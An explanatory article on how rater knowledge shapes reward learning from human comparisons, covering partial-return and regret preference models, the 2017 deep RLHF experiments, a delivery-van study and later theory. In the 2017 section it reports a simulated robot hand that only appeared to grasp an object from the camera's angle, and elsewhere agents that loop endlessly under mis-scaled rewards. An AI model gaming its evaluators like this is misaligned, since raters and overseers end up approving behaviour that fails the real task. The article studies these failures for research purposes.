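# What raters must know about an environment to give meaningful comparisons

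## What does a comparison tell a learning system, and what does it assume about the rater?

Learning from human comparisons trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. A person, called the rater, watches two short pieces of the system's behaviour, or reads two of its answers, and says which is better. Sometimes another AI model acts as the rater. Each judgement is a comparison, and the recorded answer is the label. A program uses thousands of labels to estimate a rule for scoring behaviour, and the system then trains until it scores well by that rule. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It was first used in video games and simulated robots, and became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in September 2026,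 treats RLHF as one part of the longer training process that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Comparisons are appealing largely because they require so little of raters. Lambert writes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, and someone who could never steer a many-jointed robot can still see that it has fallen over. But a label is only one bit of information, recording which of two options the rater chose. To infer a scoring rule from such labels, the program needs an assumption about how the rater made the choice. That is also an assumption about what the rater knew, though people seldom state it as one.

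### A map with six squares

Take a robot on the map below. It has to reach the charging station at C, and square E is muddy.

| A | B | C (charger) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E (mud) | F |

The robot's position is the state. In each state, it picks an action: up, down, left or right. The environment dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows from an action. Here, the robot moves one square in the direction it picked, or stays put if it hits the edge. On an icy version of the same map, "right" might move it two squares, so a good plan for the dry map could be a bad one there.

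A reward function scores each step by how well it serves the rater's goal. Suppose the rater wants the robot charged soon and kept clean. Each ordinary move costs 1, a move into the mud costs 3, and the move into the charger earns 10 and ends the episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode. Going from D up to A, across to B and on to C gives −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. Going through the mud, from D to E to B to C, gives −3 − 1 + 10 = 6. The optimal value of a state, written $V^*$, is the highest expected return achievable from it: 8 at D, 9 at A, 10 at B. ("Expected" matters only when the dynamics involve chance, as on ice, and the return is an average over what might happen.)

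The robot can learn the dynamics by driving around, but not the reward function, because only the rater knows what the rater wants. It has to learn the reward function from the rater's labels on segments. A segment is a short sequence of states and actions, and its partial return is the sum of only the rewards within that segment. For example, the segment D, A, B has a partial return of −2, and the segment D, E, B has a partial return of −4.

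### From labels to a reward function

A preference model is the assumed formula that links the rater's reward function to the probability of each label. The standard one is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big), \qquad \mathrm{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two segments, r is the reward function, and each sum is a partial return. For the two routes the difference is 2, and 1/(1 + e⁻²) is about 0.88. Under this model the rater picks the dry route 88 times in 100 and the muddy one 12 times. A difference of zero gives 50–50, and a difference of 5 gives better than 99 in 100.

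Statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Others call it Boltzmann choice, which is the same thing when there are only two options, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. Some versions, including the one in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), multiply the difference by a number β that stands for how reliably the rater picks the better item. With β at 2, the rater would pick the dry route 98 times in 100, and with β near zero the choice would be almost random. For a language model, the two items are usually two answers to the same prompt, and each gets a single score instead of a sum over steps.

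Fitting runs the formula backwards. The program starts with a guess at the reward function, $\hat r$, usually a neural network. It computes how probable each label would be if the guess were right, and then adjusts the guess so that the labels become more probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big[\mu_1 \log \hat p + \mu_2 \log (1 - \hat p)\big]$$

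Here $\hat p$ is the probability, under the current guess, that the rater prefers the first segment. The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the rater preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the rater preferred the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. The loss is the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the current guess gave to the rater's actual answer. If the guess gives the dry route a probability of 0.88, the label adds 0.13 to the loss when the rater picks that route and 2.13 when the rater picks the mud. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, then trains the agent to collect as much of the estimated reward as it can. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward function and adjust the agent directly from the labels, but they assume the same link between rewards and choices.

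Labels leave much about the reward undetermined. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so only differences count. A label also doesn't show which step the rater disliked. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons constrain the order of segments without fixing a unique reward for each step. On the map, for example, charging 1 for entering the mud and 3 for leaving it still gives the muddy route a total of −4.

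The program learns the size of a gap from the rater's inconsistency. If raters chose the dry route every time, the best-fitting gap would grow without limit; it stays at 2 because 12 labels in 100 favor the other route. Because the model uses the error rate to measure the gap, an even split counts as evidence that two segments are equally good.

Everything so far also assumes that raters judge by partial return, which covers only what happens between a segment's first and last frames. The dry segment run in reverse, from B to A to D, has the same partial return of −2 as the original, so the formula puts the choice between them at 50–50. Most people would surely prefer the robot that is heading for the charger. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar pair to argue that people judge by something closer to regret,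 meaning how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best available ones. Most of the literature still assumes partial return, according to Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) in *SP3O*.

If people judged segments exactly as the model assumes, raters would need to know fairly little. They would have to see every state and action in the segment and know what each is worth, but they would not have to understand how the environment works, because nothing after the last frame would count.

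### The 2017 experiments

Earlier researchers had trained agents on human judgements, mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, with eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agent acted and learned from an estimated reward while a rater compared pairs of clips of its behaviour and the program refitted the reward estimate to the comparisons so far. The agent never saw the true reward, and in the Atari games the team blacked out the part of the screen that showed the score.

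Most of the raters were contractors, and on the robotics tasks they knew neither the environments nor the algorithm. One of the researchers gave the comparisons for two robotics tasks, and the team supplied its own labels for new behaviors such as a backflip. A contractor received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

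The instructions reprinted in the paper come close to telling raters to judge clips the way the formula assumes they do. Raters were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They were to ignore how the agent had reached its situation, so having an extra life or being on a more advanced level did not count. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and "can't tell" comparisons were left out of the data.

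In Enduro, a driving game, the instructions asked raters to reward overtaking, but they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. This helped the agent do better than one trained by a standard algorithm on the game's own score, because that agent rarely overtook by chance. Enduro is better evidence that raters look ahead than another result from the same paper by Christiano and colleagues. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) cites that result, which is that the learned reward functions gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward. Christiano and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation for the results of a run on 1,400 synthetic labels, which came from a program that compared the true reward in each clip and not from human raters.

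The team made two allowances for human limits. It assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people slip even when the right answer is obvious. This lowers the 0.88 in the map example to 0.84 and keeps the probability from exceeding 0.95, however large the gap. The team also removed the usual penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from the robotics tasks, because a person watching a video cannot see torques.

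With 700 human labels per task, the robots came close to agents trained on the true reward. Results in the games were more mixed, and Qbert was the failure. In Qbert, the player hops between blocks to change their colour while avoiding enemies and the edge. The agent never got past the first level when trained on human labels, but with synthetic labels it eventually played nearly as well as an agent with access to the score. The algorithm could therefore learn the game, and the problem was probably the human labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short Qbert clips are confusing and hard to evaluate. They did not test this, and they gave other possible reasons for the weaker results with human labels across the games, including disagreement between contractors and labels that arrived at uneven rates. Their remarks on clip length are consistent with the suspicion. Raters needed a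 while to work out what was happening in very short clips, and longer clips were often easier to compare in the Atari games because they gave more context.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes another failure. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object without gripping anything. Raters approved because this looked like a real grasp from the camera's angle. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Nothing in the data would have revealed the problem. The labels accurately recorded what the raters thought they saw, but the fitting procedure treats labels as judgments of what the robot did, and these were judgments of how it looked on camera.

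### Five things a rater may not know

A rater who doesn't know the best achievable result may praise a mediocre segment or mark down one that made the most of a bad position. A rater may also be wrong about the dynamics. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person thinks that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, and therefore prefers the segment that heads away from the goal. Part of what happened may be out of sight, as it was with the robot hand, although theoretical work on RLHF before Lang and colleagues had assumed that the rater sees everything. Even when all the evidence is on the screen, the rater may lack the time or attention to use it. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a near-even split of labels may then mean only that the difference was hard to notice. Finally, a rater who sees two options may know nothing of the others,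 and the learning program may be mistaken about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that this second mistake is harmful in some cases and harmless in others.

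## Must a rater know the best result that was achievable?

Whether a rater must know the best achievable result depends partly on how people actually judge. A rater who judges by partial return doesn't need to know it, because partial return is just the sum of the rewards in the segment. A rater who judges by regret compares every segment with the best available behaviour, and may give a wrong label if they are mistaken about what that behaviour is.

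The map with the charger, where the optimal value is 8 at D and 10 at B, shows how much the two can differ. A robot that drives from D to A to B loses 2 on the way but reaches a square with an optimal value of 10, so it can still finish with 8, the best result achievable from D. Its regret is 0. A robot that drives from B to A to D also loses 2, but it could have had 10 and can now get only −2 + 8 = 6, so its regret is 4. The muddy route from D to E to B has a regret of 2, which equals the extra penalty for the mud.

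When the environment dynamics involve no chance, the definition is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\mathrm{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\mathrm{end}})\Big)$$

where $s_{\mathrm{start}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{end}}$ are the segment's first and last states. Knox and colleagues keep the logistic formula and put regret in place of partial return:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_2) - \mathrm{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

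The rater now picks the robot driving towards the charger over the one driving away from it 98 times in 100, up from half the time.

Regret includes partial return as one of three terms. The rater has to supply the other two, which are how much was achievable from where the segment began and how much is achievable from where it stops. These two terms matter most for short clips. If two segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the episode, the start values cancel and nothing is left to achieve at the end, so the regret and partial return models agree.

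Knox and colleagues illustrate the extra terms with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before a bad crash. In the other, a crash is already likely when the clip begins, but the car only scrapes the wall. Only the scrape incurs a penalty within its clip, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a scrape gives a reward of −5 and a crash −100. The first car could have finished with 0 and will now finish with −100, a regret of 100. The second got −5, the best it could do from its starting position, so its regret is 0. A rater who thinks a clean escape was possible would assign the second car a regret of 5 for a manoeuvre that nobody could have improved on. That mistake wouldn't change the verdict here, but it would if the other clip showed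 a car cruising along an open road.

### Good decisions and good luck

Once chance comes in, the formula above gives an agent credit for its luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins ends up with a negative regret, although buying the ticket was a poor decision. Knox and colleagues want optimal decisions to have a regret of 0 however they turn out, so for random environments they use

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

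Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each term is the expected return lost by taking one action instead of the best action in that state.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. If the win is worth only 9, the gamble averages −0.5, so the safe action has a regret of 0 and the gamble has a regret of 0.5, whether it wins or loses.

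Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. A rater who judges decisions would pick a losing gamble over a safe choice if the gamble was the right call at the time. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat the two ways of judging as separate preference models. They call the outcome-based model "change in expected return", which is the formula for deterministic environments applied to random ones. It is closely related to bootstrapped return, which replaces $V^*$ with the rater's own estimate of what follows. They also point out that the 2022 study tested people only in deterministic environments, where the two models make identical predictions. Its human results therefore can't show which model people use.

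### What unlimited labels could teach

Knox and colleagues also asked which way of judging would let a program learn more. Suppose a rater labels every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, any number of times. A preference model is identifiable if the reward function that best fits those labels always has the same optimal behaviour as the rater's own reward function, even if the two differ in other ways, such as scale.

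The proof that the regret model is identifiable relies on the fact that no segment can have a regret below 0. A segment has a regret of 0 only if every action in it was among the best available. Unlimited labels give the full ranking of segments by regret, so the segments tied for first place are exactly the optimal ones, and together they contain every optimal action in every state. Any reward function that reproduces the labels must reproduce this ranking, including the segments in first place, and therefore has the same optimal actions.

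Partial return has no such floor. The segment with the highest partial return is just the one in which the most reward arrived, and it may contain bad decisions. In the gamble example, a rater who goes by partial return and makes no mistakes prefers the winning gamble to the safe action, and the safe action to the losing gamble, whether a win is worth 11 or 9. The agent should gamble when a win is worth 11 and play safe when it is worth 9, but the labels are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot learn from them which to do. A rater who goes by regret would prefer both gambles to the safe action when a win is worth 11, and the safe action to both gambles when it is worth 9.

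A rater who makes occasional mistakes does give the program more information, because the program can infer the size of a gap from the error rate. But under the standard formula the rater would choose the safe action over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. Telling those two rates apart would take a huge number of labels, and people would also have to err at exactly the rate the formula predicts. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch". They tested it on small grids with risky squares, using 3,000 computer-generated labels per grid. Learning from regret came near the best behaviour in every test. When a risky square gave a reward of +1,000 or −50 with equal odds, learning from partial return did not come near the best behaviour on any of the ten grids, with or without noise in the labels. When the rewards were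 +100 or −1,000, it failed on all ten grids without noise and succeeded on all ten with noise.

The problem can arise even without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room immediately with a penalty of 10, or leave by another door in two steps. If each of those steps has a penalty of 4, the longer route is better, with a total penalty of 8. If each has a penalty of 6, the longer route is worse, with a total of 12. A rater who compares single steps by partial return prefers the step with the smaller penalty to the immediate exit in both cases, so the labels are the same.

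The failure that caused the most trouble in practice arises because a program can add a constant to every reward without fitting comparisons of equal-length segments any worse. That is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, but many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal. If the program adds 2 to every reward on the charger map, each ordinary move earns 1 instead of -1. The rewards fit the labels as well as before, but the robot now earns the most by driving around forever and never charging. Under the regret model, the shifted reward function would fit the labels badly, because it would make driving to the charger a mistake and therefore predict different labels.

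Researchers can fix this problem for partial return by including segments in which the episode ends early and setting the reward after the end to 0. The program can then compare an extra step with no step at all. This fix assumes that the rater also puts no value on what happens afterwards, which is false if finishing early frees the robot for other useful work.

The proof for regret also makes the large assumption that the rater knows the optimal value of every state and, at least on balance, applies it correctly in every comparison. A rater who judges by partial return needs to know less, but the program may then be unable to work out the best behaviour. With regret, the program can identify that behaviour because the rater already knows the optimal values.

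### The delivery study

To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Subjects guided a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either ended the episode. Each move subtracted 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin on a square added 1 back, and a roadblock subtracted 1 more. Houses blocked the way.

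The subjects learned all of this before they judged anything. The instructions expressed rewards in dollars and described the goal as making the most money for the van. Between the instructions, subjects drove the van on practice maps, each designed to teach one or two ideas, and they finished with two episodes on the real map. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the team left out the "can't tell" responses.

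Subjects then took a seven-question test, with questions such as what happens when the van runs into a house and whether entering the brick area is ever a good choice. The team dropped 58 of the 143 subjects because of their answers, and another 35 because they had at some point preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 subjects and 1,812 labels.

The team then gave each preference model the true rewards and measured how well it predicted those labels, using the average cross-entropy loss on labels held back from fitting (lower is better). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model assigned to the subject's actual answer.

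| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds on every pair | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The regret model predicted answers better than the other model, though it was still far from predicting individual answers reliably. The team chose many of the pairs because the two models disagree on them. Such pairs are good for telling the models apart, but the gap might be different on ordinary clips.

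A further analysis fitted the weight of each term in the regret formula to the data. With partial return weighted at 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the best result achievable from the end state and 0.53 for the best result achievable from the start state. The regret model weights all three at 1. So the subjects looked ahead almost as much as the model requires, but made only about half the required allowance for where the agent had started. This kind of error leads raters to undervalue a good recovery from a bad position.

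The team then scored the driving learned from the labels on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, counting anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The choice of model made little practical difference on a task this small when there were plenty of labels.

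But that comparison depends on data the team collected to help partial return. The first round of collection produced 1,437 human labels, in which both segments of a pair always contained the same number of steps before any ending. Learning from these labels by partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, because of the constant-shift problem, while regret scored 0.999. The team then collected more pairs, including some with segments that ended early. When it removed only those early endings from the full dataset, the scores were again −12.7 and 0.999.

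The study is good evidence that people who understand a task consider more than the frames they are shown. It can't show what people do when they don't understand the task, because the team taught every subject the rules and rewards and excluded almost two-thirds of the subjects for apparent misunderstanding or carelessness. The contractors in the 2017 experiments had far less preparation. Knox and colleagues made the map hard enough that the best move was often not obvious, so their subjects were not perfect judges of $V^*$. But the subjects all knew the rules, and the study never varied how much they knew, so it doesn't measure how quickly labels get worse as raters know less.

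### Missing a shortcut

In a small example, a robot stands on square 3 of a corridor with seven squares in a row, and its charger is on square 7. A tunnel leads from square 1 to square 7 in a single step, but the rater doesn't know about it. Every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the charger adds nothing, so the optimal value of a square is minus the fewest steps needed to reach the charger from there.

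The rater compares two segments of two steps each. In one, the robot goes left, from 3 to 2 to 1. In the other, it goes right, from 3 to 4 to 5. The rater believes the charger is 4 steps from the start, and so thinks the robot on the left has moved away from the charger and is now 6 steps from it, while the robot on the right has covered half the distance. In fact, the charger is 3 steps from the start through a tunnel, and the robot on the left is about to enter that tunnel.

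| | Goes left | Goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Steps still to go, as the rater sees it | 6 | 2 |
| Regret, as the rater sees it | −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 | −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 |
| Steps still to go, with the tunnel | 1 | 2 |
| True regret | −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0 | −3 − (−2 − 2) = 1 |

Under the regret formula, this rater would choose the right-hand segment 98 times in 100. A rater who knew about the tunnel would choose the left-hand one 73 times in 100. The mistaken rater is also more consistent, so the labels don't look uncertain.

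Both segments begin on square 3, so whatever the rater believes about that square cancels out, and the preference flips only because the rater is wrong about square 1. When segments share a start, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume in their comparisons, a rater needs to know only how good each ending is. If the starts differ, the rater also has to judge what was possible from each, which the subjects in the delivery experiment did only partly.

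Suppose a program's model of the environment includes the tunnel, and the program assumes that the rater knows about it too. It has to find a reward function under which going right is better by 4, and a penalty of 6 or more for using the tunnel works. The program would infer that the rater dislikes tunnels, and the robot would take the long way round. More labels from the same rater would only increase the program's confidence in this conclusion. The proof of identifiability doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees the best behaviour only when the labels reflect the true regrets.

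Partial return gives both segments a score of −2 and so predicts an even split. If a rater judged this way, not knowing about the tunnel would do no harm, but their comparisons would also give the robot no reason to prefer one way over the other.

### Which future should the rater imagine?

An obvious objection to the regret model is that raters often can't know $V^*$, since finding the best behaviour is usually the reason for training an agent. Knox and colleagues accept that their model assumes people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, and that this assumption will hold less well where raters have less expertise.

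Assmus and colleagues offer a way to avoid this problem in SP3O, a 2026 training method that learns directly from comparisons of segments without fitting a reward function. In their preference model, the rater adds the reward within a segment to the reward they expect the agent to collect afterwards. Because this forecast is about the agent they are watching, the rater doesn't have to know what a perfect agent would do next, and the clips give some evidence of what this one is likely to do.

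This solves the problem for the rater in the corridor, at least for a while. If the robot hasn't learned to use the tunnel either, it will turn round at square 1 and walk 6 steps to the charger. The rater's forecast is then correct, and so is the label, because going left really is worse for this robot. If the robot starts using the tunnel, a rater who sees it do so can change the forecast. Assmus and colleagues prove that accurate labels of this kind are enough to improve an agent step by step. The direction of improvement calculated from segments matches the one calculated from whole episodes, provided the clips show the agent being trained. But labels that are correct for the current robot also steer it away from square 1, and if it never enters the tunnel, raters will have no reason to revise the forecast. The method also needs fresh labels throughout training, because the correct forecast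 changes as the agent changes.

Raters will get some forecasts wrong, and the analysis allows for errors up to a fixed size. These errors matter less with longer segments, because the forecast begins further in the future, where rewards count for less. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, a forecasting error keeps 96% of its weight with five-step segments and 61% with fifty-step ones. But a rater with a fixed amount of viewing time gets through fewer long segments, which makes the estimate noisier. The best length balances these two effects, and it grows with the viewing time available.

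Programs produced all the labels in the SP3O experiments. For the simulated robots, a program computed preferences from the true reward, using the reward the agent later collected in that run as the forecast. No human rater has that information. In the other experiment, which trained a language model to write less toxic text, an automatic toxicity scorer compared individual sentences without a forecast. The results show that the method works when the forecasts are good, but the experiments did not test whether people can make good forecasts.

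Unlike regret, the forecast in SP3O also leaves out the start of the segment, so a car that escapes a crash with a scrape scores lower than a car on an open road, however well it was driven. Knox and colleagues had tried a similar model on their human labels, adding partial return to the optimal value of the end state and ignoring the start. Regret did as well or better at every dataset size. This is some evidence for allowing for a bad start, although the subjects made only about half of the full allowance.

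Even a rater who knows the best behaviour may do harm by assuming the agent will achieve it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or by a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater prefers it for that reason and training produces a merely decent driver, the car may go over the edge. They argue that raters should judge actions by what the agent will be able to do after training. In their simplest version of the problem, a risky action leads to a state where the agent must choose between winning and losing, with equal amounts at stake. Taking the risk is worthwhile only if the trained agent will choose correctly more than half the time.

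That gives raters something else to know, which may be harder to determine than $V^*$ because it depends on the learning algorithm and on how many labels the agent will get. Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal belief as a theoretical reference point and don't suggest that anyone compute it. They also note that with unlimited, error-free labels and an agent that can learn any behaviour, raters should go back to assuming that the agent will do as well as possible. In their experiment with people, beliefs about an agent's abilities changed the labels, and simple prompting could shift those beliefs. Two raters who want the same thing and understand the environment equally well may therefore still disagree because they expect different things of the agent.

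The same issue arises with unfinished text. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge a partial line of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what else the writer could have done. In their illustration, one partial path leads toward the best outcome and the other toward a mediocre one. A rater who expects the first to continue well prefers it, but a rater who expects it to go wrong may prefer the second. Their version of regret is the result the best agent could expect minus the result the agent that produced the text can expect. Taken literally, this means a rater would need to know both. They base their claim about human judgement on earlier findings in cognitive psychology, which make it plausible for reasoning steps but don't measure how well raters foresee where a step will lead.

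### When a program reads regret as reward

If people judge by something closer to regret, systems that fit human labels with the partial-return formula use the wrong model of those labels, yet many of these systems work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, using computer-generated labels that follow the regret model exactly.

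In this case, the program learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. This is the negative of a single step's regret, so the best action in any state scores 0 and every other action scores less. For the robot at B on the charger map, moving into the charger scores 0. Bumping against the top edge of the map and staying put wastes a move and scores −1. Going back to A scores −2, and driving down into the mud scores −4.

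If the estimate is perfect, treating it as a reward function does no damage. No action scores above 0, so the highest possible total is 0, and the agent can get it only by taking a best action every time. The advantage is even easier to learn from than the true reward. The true reward for leaving D doesn't reflect the charger two squares further on, but the advantage already accounts for later rewards, so the robot can pick the highest-scoring action in each square.

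If the estimate is slightly off, the earlier problem with constants returns. Suppose the program's scores are all too high by 1.5, an error that comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal. Moving into the charger then scores 1.5 and ends the episode, while bumping against the edge scores 0.5 and can be repeated. A robot that maximises its total will stay at B and bump against the edge forever. If the scores are all too low, every extra step lowers the total, and the agent may rush to end the episode in a bad way when the good way is far off.

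In 1,080 training runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the scores as reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the direction of the difference matched a prediction based on whether the agent could gain by looping. Adding segments that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 there, brought the best score in each state closer to 0 but not all the way. Taking the highest-scoring action without adding up scores is more reliable, because a constant error then doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. Knox and colleagues warn that the good average result doesn't justify trusting the partial-return model, because the bias towards or against finishing is arbitrary and occurs often.

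Learning an advantage has another drawback, even when the estimate is accurate. A reward function describes what the rater wants, so an agent can use it to make a new plan if the environment changes. An advantage only describes which actions were best in one environment. If the top row of the charger map were blocked, the advantage at D would still favour going up. An advantage learned from the corridor rater would also preserve that rater's mistake, by giving a low score to walking towards a tunnel the rater did not know about.

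Chatbots fit this account well. Developers usually train a model to score single answers and then have the chatbot produce high-scoring ones, treating each turn as if nothing followed it. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a good conversation may need a clarifying question that achieves nothing by itself. If the score is an advantage, the practice is correct and developers can keep the same code. Knox and colleagues offer this as a more consistent reading of existing practice, not as a finding about how chatbot raters think. It holds only if raters had already considered where each answer would lead the conversation when they compared the two.

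## What happens when a rater is wrong about how the environment works?

Marklund and Van Roy's rater believes in a shortcut that doesn't exist, the opposite mistake to that of the rater in the corridor, who didn't know about a real tunnel. A robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. The rater thinks the grid wraps round from left to right, so a single step away from the treasure looks better to them than two steps towards it.

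A made-up example shows what a program would infer from that label. A robot starts on square 2 of a row of six squares, with treasure on square 6. Each move gives a reward of -1, except the move onto the treasure, which gives 10 and ends the task. In one segment the robot goes left to square 1, and in the other it goes right to square 4. The rater thinks square 1 is one move from the treasure, which would make it worth 10. It is actually five moves away and worth 6. Square 4 is worth 9 either way.

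Marklund and Van Roy compare three scores that a rater might give a segment. One is the partial return. Another is the cumulative advantage, which is regret with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The third is the bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's own forecast to the partial return:

$$\mathrm{bootstrapped}(\sigma) = \sum_{\sigma} r + V(s_{\mathrm{end}})$$

Here $V$ is whatever the rater expects to follow from the segment's last state, whether or not that expectation is correct.

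| Score | Left | Right | What the model assumes about the rater's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | They have no effect on the label |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −2 | They affect the label and are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 + 10 = 9 | −2 + 9 = 7 | They affect the label and may be wrong |

The last two scores both favour the left-hand segment by 2, so both predict that this rater will choose it 88 times in 100. But they lead to different inferences from the label. A program that assumes cumulative advantage treats the rater's belief that going left is best as correct. If its model of the environment also includes a wall on the left, it can make that belief consistent with the wall only by assigning a large reward to moving left from square 1. A robot trained on that reward function would go to the wall and push against it.

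A program that assumes bootstrapped return estimates both $r$ and $V$. It can attribute the rater's enthusiasm for square 1 to $V$, then discard $V$ and plan with $r$ and its own knowledge of the grid. With that plan, the robot goes right and gets the treasure.

### Telling a reward from a forecast

A program can separate $r$ from $V$ because the forecast counts once, at the end of a segment, while the reward for a square counts every time the robot passes through it. Suppose the same rater compares a robot that goes from square 2 to 1 and back with one that goes from square 2 to 3 and back. Both segments have a total reward of −2 and end on the same square, so the rater's beliefs about the future cancel out and the labels split evenly. A rater who wanted the robot at the left wall would prefer the first segment. If the rater favours square 1 only when a segment ends there, the rater must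 expect something good to follow from it.

Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem makes this idea general. It rests on two axioms:

1. Some reward function captures the rater's preferences between complete, endless futures, so that the rater prefers whichever future has more expected reward.
2. The rater prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the whole future that they imagine unfolding from it.

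The imagined future depends on the rater's beliefs about what the robot will do and how the environment works, both of which may be wrong. The theorem is that some pair of $r$ and $V$ reproduces all of the rater's preferences between segments, and that in any such pair, $r$ ranks complete futures just as the rater would. The program doesn't need information about the rater's beliefs.

For the first part, the proof subtracts the long-run average from each reward, because the total over an endless future can be infinite. The total for the imagined future is then the sum of the relative rewards inside the segment and $V$, a finite forecast from the segment's last state.

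For the second part, the proof shows that two substantially different reward functions can't both fit. It considers only segments that end in the same state, so that $V$ cancels, and rescales rewards so that the worst step gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose one candidate gives some step 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. The rater compares a very long segment that repeats this step with an equally long one that mixes the best and worst steps half and half. The repeated step scores higher than the mixture under the first candidate and lower under the second, so the rater's choice eliminates one of them. Any remaining candidates differ only in scale and by a constant, neither of which matters in futures that never end, although a constant caused trouble in tasks that end at the charger.

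### Where the separation breaks down

The proof joins steps into segments even when one step could not lead to the next, so some segments are physically impossible. In practice, a program assumes the logistic formula, which lets it use short, realistic segments, but it then depends on people's error rates following that formula.

The theorem also assumes the rater believes that a segment has only a temporary effect, so that in the long run the share of time the robot spends in each state doesn't depend on where it starts. A rater who thinks that one segment leaves the robot stuck in a pit forever, while the other leads to the treasure, breaks this assumption. A program might still handle this case by giving the pit a very low $V$, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

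To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there. One knew that the walls were solid. The other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so this rater valued every corner highly. The raters labelled pairs of short random segments. The program recovered the same reward function from either rater, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 labels. The delivery study used an eighth as many labels on a grid four times the size. At the pace of the 2017 experiments, one person would need between 12 and 21 hours to give 15,000 labels.

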